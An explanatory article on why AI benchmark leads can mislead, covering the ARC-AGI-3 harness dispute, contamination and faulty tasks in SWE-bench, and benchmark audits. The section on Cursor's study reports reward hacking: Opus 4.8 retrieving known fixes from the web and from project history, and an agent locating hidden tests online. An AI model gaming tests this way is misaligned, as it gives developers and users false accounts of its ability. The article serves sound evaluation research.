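Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 is a well-known example of comparing two models by different methods. Google reported 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini had written out 32 solutions to each question. If enough of them agreed, Google counted the majority answer, and otherwise it counted the answer that Gemini gave directly. GPT-4 had given one answer per question after seeing five sample questions with their answers. Google's technical report also contained the two like-for-like comparisons:

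| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer after five sample questions | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 solutions, with voting | 90.0% | 87.3% |

On MMLU, GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points with one method, and Gemini Ultra led by 2.7 points with the other, which used 32 solutions per question. Google's launch table compared Gemini's higher score with GPT-4's lower one, which gave Gemini a lead of 3.6 points. Google also announced that Gemini was the first model to outperform human experts on the test, but it beat the experts' score of 89.8% only with the 32-solution method.

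A similar dispute followed the launch of xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's chart for the mathematics contest AIME 2025 placed Grok 3 above OpenAI's o3-mini, with Grok 3 scoring 93.3%. That score came from a majority vote over 64 answers. OpenAI employees objected that the chart compared it with o3-mini's single-answer score and left out o3-mini's 64-answer score. A table that Google published with Gemini 2.5 Pro a month later gave single-answer scores of 77.3% for Grok 3 and 86.5% for o3-mini at its high setting.

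Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. It had, but those compared OpenAI's own models with one another. The 93.3% was a real result for anyone willing to pay for 64 answers to every problem, but it did not show that Grok 3 was better than o3-mini, because the chart did not include a score for o3-mini with the same number of attempts.

### Tools, memory and time limits

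SWE-bench Verified tests agents, which are models that carry out a task step by step with tools such as a file editor. It contains 500 real programming problems and has some flaws. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, by up to 15. Epoch considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a test, especially for weaker models. Many of the leads that companies advertise are much smaller than these effects, such as Meta's 1.4-point lead over Opus 5 on DeepSWE.

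Some tools change what the test measures. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run its own code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its human tests had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

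In any long task, the history eventually exceeds what the model can take in at once, so the harness must either drop some of it or condense it. OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3, described below, was mainly about this choice.

Evaluators who set time limits must decide what to do with unfinished answers. In one experiment, Epoch AI limited each response to ten minutes and counted it as wrong if it still failed after three retries. For its public results, Epoch AI normally repeats failed requests until they work. On its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize notes that missing outputs count as incorrect, but it dropped the score for Opus 4.8's "max" run on ARC-AGI-2.

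### Missing tasks and unreliable providers

Developers sometimes run only part of a benchmark. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with its infrastructure. This adds uncertainty, though it isn't necessarily unfair. A model that solves 334 of 477 problems scores 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it failed all 23 missing problems, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. A rival that scored 69% on the full set could therefore be better or worse.

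The company that runs the model can also affect the score. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and testers often rent access from a hosting provider rather than run the model themselves. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same, and found that every model's score varied between providers. Some providers refused requests when traffic was heavy. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off below the advertised length limit. One ignored the reasoning setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

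The effect on published scores is somewhat smaller than this experiment suggests, because Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers. But testers in a hurry may miss the errors, and Epoch AI found more problems with new models, which people want to test quickly.

The same model can score differently depending on the interface used to access it. OpenAI has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, in which a model deals with simulated customers.

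### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a model takes, not only on the share of games it wins. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in its human baseline by the number the model took, and squares the result. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the last has five times the weight of the first. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that in April the baseline changed from the second-best human to the median one, which made high scores somewhat easier to get.

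ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. Because a model has to finish one level to reach the next, this limit prevents it from earning points on later levels, which carry more weight. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that the effect is negligible, because a level that took so many actions would earn at most 4%. That is right for the level itself but leaves out the later ones.

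The paper announced that official scores would come without a harness, meaning with only a minimal one that gave every model the same prompt and no tools. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had prepared it for the test. Its evidence came from researchers it had hired to build harnesses around three public games. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, because the harness suited some games and not others.

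In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, and two weeks later Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI found its result puzzling because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. On 29 July OpenAI published an explanation, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

After each action, the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning, the working the model writes for itself before it replies. Sol could see its earlier moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. When the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including Sol's early moves.

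OpenAI reran the 25 public games, this time keeping the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and using "compaction", which summarises old history rather than deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, and trains its models to work with them. It argued that ARC Prize had tested Sol under conditions that few users would encounter.

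This is a strong argument about Sol, but it doesn't show that Sol is better than Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol with Opus 5's 30.2%. The first figure is for the public games and the second is for the 55 "semi-private" ones, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to companies' servers during a test. With the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If its new score dropped in the same proportion, Sol would get about 22% on the semi-private games, well below Opus 5. This estimate is crude, and nobody knows how much Opus 5 would have gained from similar settings.

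The Decoder also reports that ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. This is unresolved, but if true, it favours OpenAI's side, because the two models did not play under equal conditions even in the official test.

ARC Prize replied that it used one standard approach, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. François Chollet, its co-founder, then agreed with much of OpenAI's case. He ruled out any harness that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

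### Two harnesses with two labels

ARC Prize put this into practice when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 2 September. It ran the model with the Standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and with the Provider Adapter harness, which adds OpenAI's two settings. These are the scores for the semi-private games, with costs to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
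|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The effect of one setting depends on another. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only three with the adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every effort level. In the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, so a larger test budget does not explain the better score under OpenAI's settings.

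OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that "Astra also saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" but does not name the harness. Many news reports then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin pointed out in The Next Web, whose own launch coverage had made the same comparison, that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still far ahead of Sol, but by about 55 points rather than 92.

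ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now allows both harnesses and requires every result to be labeled. Models get no tools unless the published configuration lists them, and web search stays off because it could leak the semi-private games. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences between the adapter scores in the table may be due to chance.

The policy also has rules against favouritism. AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors, but they get no early access to the hidden games and cannot delay or edit results. Staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about its models. Three outside academics review the policy, but not individual results.

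ARC Prize's own evidence conflicts with the policy's statement that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. The April paper describes the public games as easier, and both Sol and Opus 4.8 scored higher on them. This matters because ARC Prize compares a system's scores on the two sets when deciding whether to verify an outside entry, so it needs to know which score should be higher.

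### Did the standard test stay the same?

Comparing 62.7% with 7.8% is fair only if the Standard harness was the same in July and September, which it probably was. ARC Prize had rewritten the prompt by 1 June, before it tested Sol. OpenAI said in July that the model kept its visible notes but lost its private reasoning, which also fits ARC Prize's description of the Standard harness in September. The toolkit's changelog has no entry after April, but this is weak evidence because the changelog covers the games and the scoring rather than the harness. ARC Prize publishes the harness code, and a record of the exact version used for each score would show whether the harness changed.

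The spending limit is a bigger problem. The testing policy limits the cost of each semi-private run to $10,000, and the leaderboard, according to its own note, shows only systems below that amount. All 12 Astra runs cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize doesn't explain the exception in the policy or in its article on Astra.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on the first set of ARC puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported a score of 75.7% within a $10,000 spending limit and, separately, 87.5% for a version that used 172 times as much computing power.

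The spending limit could affect the comparison between Astra and Sol. When Opus 4.8's run went over $10,000 in June, ARC Prize said it would set a hard maximum for each game from then on. Split evenly over 55 games, $10,000 is about $180 per game, while Astra's best standard run cost about $475 per game. If Sol played under a strict limit and Astra did not, part of Astra's lead comes from a larger test budget. The budget difference is unlikely to explain most of a 55-point gap, but ARC Prize could remove the doubt by publishing the limit for each run.

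### Equal conditions or the developer's own settings?

By late 2026 the choice of harness determined which company led. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard scores for three newer models from the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but this must be the adapter score because Fable's standard score is much lower.

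| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness and trails it by two with the adapter. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a slightly lower Standard score for Fable, 79%, which would still put it first. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore both claim the state of the art on ARC-AGI-3 if they name the harness. The harness is easy to overlook in ARC Prize's results table, which has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the Standard harness below GPT-6's 99.95% from the adapter.

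ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows a direct comparison of models because they all use the same interface. If each company brings its own software, the highest score may reflect better engineering rather than a better model. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should cope with these conditions, since it receives all the information it needs and can decide for itself what to write down. The standard scores also still separate the models, while the adapter scores are so close to 100% that they give almost no indication of which model is best.

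Identical test conditions can suit one model better than another. The Standard harness keeps visible notes and deletes private reasoning, so it rewards models that write good notes. OpenAI's models learn in training to rely on reasoning that stays available, which the harness deletes. In June, ARC Prize found a similar bias in its first prompt, which worked worse for GPT and Gemini models than for others. Readers therefore can't tell from a low Standard score alone whether a model is bad at the games or bad at leaving itself notes.

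OpenAI recommends that people who compare models use the settings in its own products, because these best match real use. This is right for a customer choosing a product, who gets the model together with its memory features and has no reason to care how well it would work without them. The recommendation is less convincing for ranking models, because it lets each competitor choose its own test conditions. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for programming tests. It considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models, but thinks that measuring what the best systems can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. It adds that tuning the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test.

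Chollet's rule, which allows general settings and forbids help designed for the benchmark, is a sensible compromise, but what it allows will change. The ARC-AGI-3 paper predicted that companies would build the best ideas from third-party harnesses into their own products. Once an idea is part of a company's standard service, every customer can use it and the rule permits it.

Outside developers have changed the test setup much more than OpenAI did with its two settings. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% with Schema on the public games. Extra attempts contributed to that figure, because the team reran every game on which Sol had scored below 80, at a higher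 reasoning effort, and kept the better result. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, likewise report 99.95% for Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% officially. ARC Prize has not verified the Schema scores and does not ordinarily check outside entries.

GPT-5.6 Sol has scores of 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.4% on the same 25 public games. The lowest is best for comparing Sol with other models that used the same harness, and the middle one is closest to what a ChatGPT or Codex user would get. Neither is a good estimate of the most that Sol can do, which a regulator would need to know when deciding whether the model has crossed a danger threshold.

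## What if the model has seen the test, or the test is faulty?

A comparison with equal settings is still unfair if one model has already seen the answers, or if the test marks right answers as wrong. SWE-bench, for years the standard test of programming ability, turned out to have both problems. Each of its tasks comes from an open-source project, whose code anyone can read. The model gets the code and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. Tests that the model cannot see then check that its change works and breaks nothing else. The benchmark also stores a reference fix, the change that the project's own programmers made.

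In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the most popular version, and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Later that year it withdrew the recommendation.

### How answers reach the model

A model can train on a benchmark's answers even if nobody copied the benchmark, because developers train models on the same public projects that benchmark makers use. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found that more than 85% of the projects they draw on appear in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training. Such collections usually hold a recent copy of each project, and a copy made after the bug was fixed includes the reference fix, which is the benchmark's answer. More than half of the reference fixes in the six benchmarks were still in the projects' code.

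Release notes and discussions can also reveal answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's private reasoning included the detail that Django had added such an option around version 4.1, so the model had the information it needed to write the code.

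Exam questions spread in much the same way. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, the 57-subject exam, were already online. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, also searches the web for test questions, because developers do not fully disclose their training data. A match makes exposure likely but doesn't prove that a particular model trained on that page.

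Sometimes the task itself contains the answer. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues found in 2024 that for 32.67% of successful SWE-bench fixes, the solution was in the bug report or the comments below it.

Models with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. Jain measured this for Cursor, which makes a programming tool, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Another model reviewed the records of all 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at maximum effort, on SWE-bench Pro. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix rather than worked it out. Usually Opus had found the fix on the web, but in 9% of all attempts it had searched the project's stored history for the later change that repaired the bug. One agent found a copy of SWE-bench online, including the hidden tests.

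Cursor then deleted the history and blocked nearly all internet access, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 103 tasks. The model had retrieved the answer on about 400 tasks, so it could probably have solved around three-quarters of those by itself. Some of the loss may have come from blocking legitimate uses of the internet.

Blocking access to the answers can change which model leads. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, beat the older Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points when the models had open access but lost by 4.5 points when they didn't. Opus 4.6 had rarely looked anything up, and its score barely changed. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from the test files.

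### Can the model recite the answer?

The most direct way to tell whether a model saw a test in training is to ask it for the answer without showing it the code. OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the reference fix and the hidden tests, and up to 15 turns to get details of the task from GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One model judged how much each reply revealed about the task, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much. OpenAI staff read the most serious cases that the company published.

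All three models reproduced reference fixes or the code those fixes changed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment that the fix had deleted. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID number and gave details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Such precise recall is very hard to explain unless the text was in the training data. But OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so readers can't tell how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered.

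In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the tasks that models appeared to have seen before. They revealed each task description to a model piece by piece, and human experts judged whether its replies contained details it had not yet received. Every model they tested showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the fix or the tests.

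The 65% figure includes weaker signs of memorisation, such as naming the right file, which a model can sometimes guess. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) found that models given only the bug report could name the faulty file up to 76% of the time for files in the benchmark and up to 53% of the time for files outside it. The difference between these figures is better evidence of memorisation than the 76% itself.

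A model may have seen a test's answers even if it cannot recite them. Wu and colleagues point out that it may have learned the idea behind a fix and express it in different code. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer programming benchmark, found little overlap between models' solutions and the reference code, but acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination. It also reports that when Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, the company screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores.

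Researchers can also check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to the exact text of a test. But companies often do not reveal these probabilities, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that the method often cannot separate seen from unseen text in modern models.

### New questions in the same style

If a model recites a test answer, it has seen that answer, but this doesn't show how much seeing it raised the model's score. To measure that, researchers can write a new test that closely resembles the old one. The best-known example is GSM1k, from the data company Scale AI, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It contains 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems from 2021.

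The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. When shown four old problems and a new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new ones were, if anything, slightly easier.

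Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and most versions of Microsoft's Phi and the French company Mistral's models showed a drop. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or none. Either their developers had kept the old problems out of the training data, or the models could solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

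A test like GSM1k therefore measures how much a score is inflated, and a model can pass it even if it trained on the original. Even the models whose scores dropped could reason to some extent. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Rewriting old questions takes less work than inventing new ones. In the MMLU study, accuracy fell by an average of seven points when the researchers referred to things indirectly instead of naming them. But indirect wording can also make a question harder, so some of the fall may not be due to memorization.

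Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out for SWE-bench Verified. They disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it, without changing what it did. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The new names had the largest effect, and rewording the task description had almost none by itself.

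As a control, the researchers disguised 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.27% (19 tasks) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise does not in itself make tasks harder. But on SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the number of tasks this model solved by about a quarter. A drop of that size here would be only four or five tasks, which random variation could easily mask.

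The falls may also overstate how much of the test the models memorised. A programmer who knew Django well would work more slowly if somebody renamed everything in it, even if they had never seen the answers. Knowing Django is a real advantage when working on Django, but it is weaker evidence of how well a model would handle a company's private code.

### Tasks from before and after the training cutoff

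A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. Tasks from after that date cannot have been in the data, so a model that does much worse on them may have memorised the older ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of 110 newer tasks from a different benchmark. Disguising the older tasks lowered its score by only 11 points. The newer tasks are probably harder, so we can't attribute the whole gap of almost 30 points to memorisation. The newer tasks also stop being a test on unseen material once a later model trains on them.

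Wu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by dividing the tasks within a single benchmark. They first test whether a model was trained on a project's code. They choose fragments that appear several times in the code and end in a word that is hard to guess and rare elsewhere, then ask the model to supply that word. If a model that was not trained on the project would get each word right 10% of the time, it would get about two of 20 right, and its chance of getting eight or more would be about one in 2,400. Eight correct answers would therefore be strong evidence that the project was in the training data, although fragments from one project are not fully independent.

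The second step is to check whether the reference fix was still in the project's code at the training cutoff. If it was, the task counts as exposed. Wu and colleagues tried the method on three open models with public training data. Given one exposed task and one clean one, the method would rank the exposed task as more suspicious about 90% of the time.

Removing the exposed tasks lowered the success rates of the ten best entries by more than 20% in relative terms (a drop from 50% to 40% is a 20% fall) on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. The fall shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, which fits the GSM1k finding that stronger models depend less on having seen the test. However, most of the remaining tasks are ones whose fix the project later replaced, and these may be unusually difficult. The method also shows only that a model had the chance to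 learn an answer, not that it remembered it.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to repair a faulty test. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, and the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

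OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests insist on a detail that the description does not mention | 49 | The solution must contain a function called "get_annotation" |
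| The tests check for features that the description does not mention | 26 | The reference fix dealt with three bugs, and the description covers one |
| Other faults | 7 | – |

The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model often failed them, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. A system that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points, or about 13 tasks, above the record. A new record on SWE-bench Verified could therefore mean very little.

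The true share of faulty tasks could be higher, since the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Any tests that are too lenient would mostly be among those, because a model rarely fails them.

The limit of 83.6% isn't absolute either. The engineers judged the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible, yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points. OpenAI explains this by saying that a model that remembers a project's history can supply details missing from the description, as GPT-5.2 did with "edit_only". Contamination and faulty tests therefore make each other worse. A score well above 83.6% would probably reflect memory, lucky guesses or mistakes in the audit.

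### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro mainly because it seemed less contaminated. The same attempts to extract answers had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model had recited a complete reference fix. Scale AI made the benchmark. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says the public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified has only Python tasks.

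The best score on those 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two groups then reviewed those tasks separately.

In one review, AI agents built on Codex examined the code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, repeating this several times for each task. A researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The engineers formed their own view before they could see the filter's analysis. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

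Some of the faults are tiny. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it, but did not name a replacement.

### How can a model pass a broken task?

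If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score 80.3%, which is about 587 of the 731 tasks. The agents' count leaves 531 tasks with no known faults. A model that solved all of those would still need to pass 56 broken tasks, worth 7.7 points, to reach 587. The engineers' count leaves 482 sound tasks, so the model would need to pass 105 broken ones, worth 14.4 points. The real numbers are probably higher, because a model is unlikely to solve every sound task. One that solved 90% of the 531 would have to pass 109 of the 200 broken tasks.

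The simplest explanation is that some tests are too lenient, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agents found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of tasks (about 30), and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69). This is only part of the explanation, because even a model that passed all of these tasks would still need to pass at least 26 other broken ones by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

A model can also guess what an overly strict test requires, for instance by choosing a function name that matches others in the project. It can remember the reference fix or look it up. Opus 4.8 still scored 73.0%, or about 534 tasks, when Cursor deleted the project's history and blocked nearly all internet access. That is three more tasks than the agents considered sound and 52 more than the engineers did, so some passes must have come from lenient tests, guessing or memory, unless the reviewers were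 too strict.

The faults in SWE-bench Pro both raise and lower scores, and a score does not show by how much. Some tests are so strict that they fail good solutions, while others are so lenient that they pass bad ones. A model that has the reference fix can pass both kinds. Passing a sound test does not guarantee good work either. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that software project maintainers would reject many of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

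### When the auditor is a competitor

OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting SWE-bench Pro, because it sells models that compete on such benchmarks and it did badly on this one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro in the Coding Agent Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in mid-June, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points overall and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

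There are still good reasons to take the audits seriously. Before OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' history. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and publicly recommended SWE-bench Pro, so both audits exposed its own mistakes. OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model.

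The best independent check is *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent using Anthropic's Opus 4.7 inspected the tasks in 168 benchmarks. The agent had no access to OpenAI's article, but it found major faults in both of the faulty SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI describes in detail.

The two teams disagree more about how many tasks are faulty. On SWE-bench Pro, Wang and colleagues' agent found major faults in 85 tasks and only minor ones, which a competent programmer could overcome with some effort, in another 142. Together these tasks make up 31% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's estimate, but those with major faults make up less than 12%. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent found 57 faulty tasks, 21 of them with major faults, while OpenAI's engineers considered 82 seriously faulty. Strong evidence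 shows that both benchmarks have many faults, but the "30% broken" figure depends on how serious a fault has to be to count.

### How common are faulty tasks elsewhere?

Wang and colleagues took their 168 benchmarks from a leading AI conference and the launch reports of five recent models. They included a test from the launch reports only if at least two of the reports used it. For each task, the agent had to imagine giving the instructions to five experienced people in the field. A fault counted as major if most of them could not work out what the test required, however skilled they were. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

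The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and programming (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%). Answers in mathematics are often a single number, which is easy to mark. Safety tests often rely on another model's judgement or on a list of criteria, which leaves more room for error. The rates for seven benchmarks that AI companies commonly cite also vary widely:

| Benchmark | Tasks checked | Major faults | Only minor faults |
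|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 198 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.2% | 7.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5.6% | 21.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 369 | 16.3% | 20.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 500 of 2,500 | 27.4% | 13.8% |
| GDPval (office work) | 220 | 36.4% | 43.2% |

These figures are estimates because the agent makes mistakes. When people checked 56 of its major findings on 12 leading benchmarks, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for all the agent's major findings, the overall rate of major faults would be about 19% rather than 25.7%. But the agent also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed repairs for 21 faults, and an audit that could also read records of models' attempts fully identified 14 of them.

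Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the order of some models. A fault that lowered every model's score equally would not change the ranking, so faults matter more for a state-of-the-art claim when they affect models differently. For example, one model may happen to write its answers in the format the test expects.

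Koyejo and Sang Truong, a doctoral student at Stanford, led the development of a method for finding faulty questions with less work, described in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). Researchers usually summarise a model's results as an average, which makes sense only if the questions measure much the same ability. The method flags questions whose results do not fit this assumption, such as those that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then explains what may be wrong with each question, and a person decides whether it is faulty. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. The method is less suited to finding lenient questions that every model passes.

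The 5% fault rate often associated with the Stanford work is easy to misread because it refers to two different things. Stanford HAI's news article *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) says that as many as one benchmark in 20 is invalid. In the paper itself, 5% is the share of faulty questions in GSM8K, a figure taken from earlier research. Neither figure contradicts the 25.7% in Wang and colleagues' audit, which covers many harder and more complicated tests and also counts unclear instructions as faults.

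Even a small share of faulty questions can change how models rank. Stanford HAI describes a benchmark question whose correct answer was "$5", but the scoring program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00", so a model could lose points for formatting alone. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second after researchers corrected the benchmark. Koyejo and Truong want benchmark makers to keep correcting their tests after publication. Koyejo says most accept that the tests should be more reliable but are often reluctant to commit to the work.

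## Is the lead larger than chance would produce?

A model can lead by luck even when the test is sound, the conditions are equal and the model hasn't seen the answers. A different set of questions might have favoured its rival, or the model might have answered the same questions differently if tested again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that AI developers usually print the best score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead.

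### The standard error of a score

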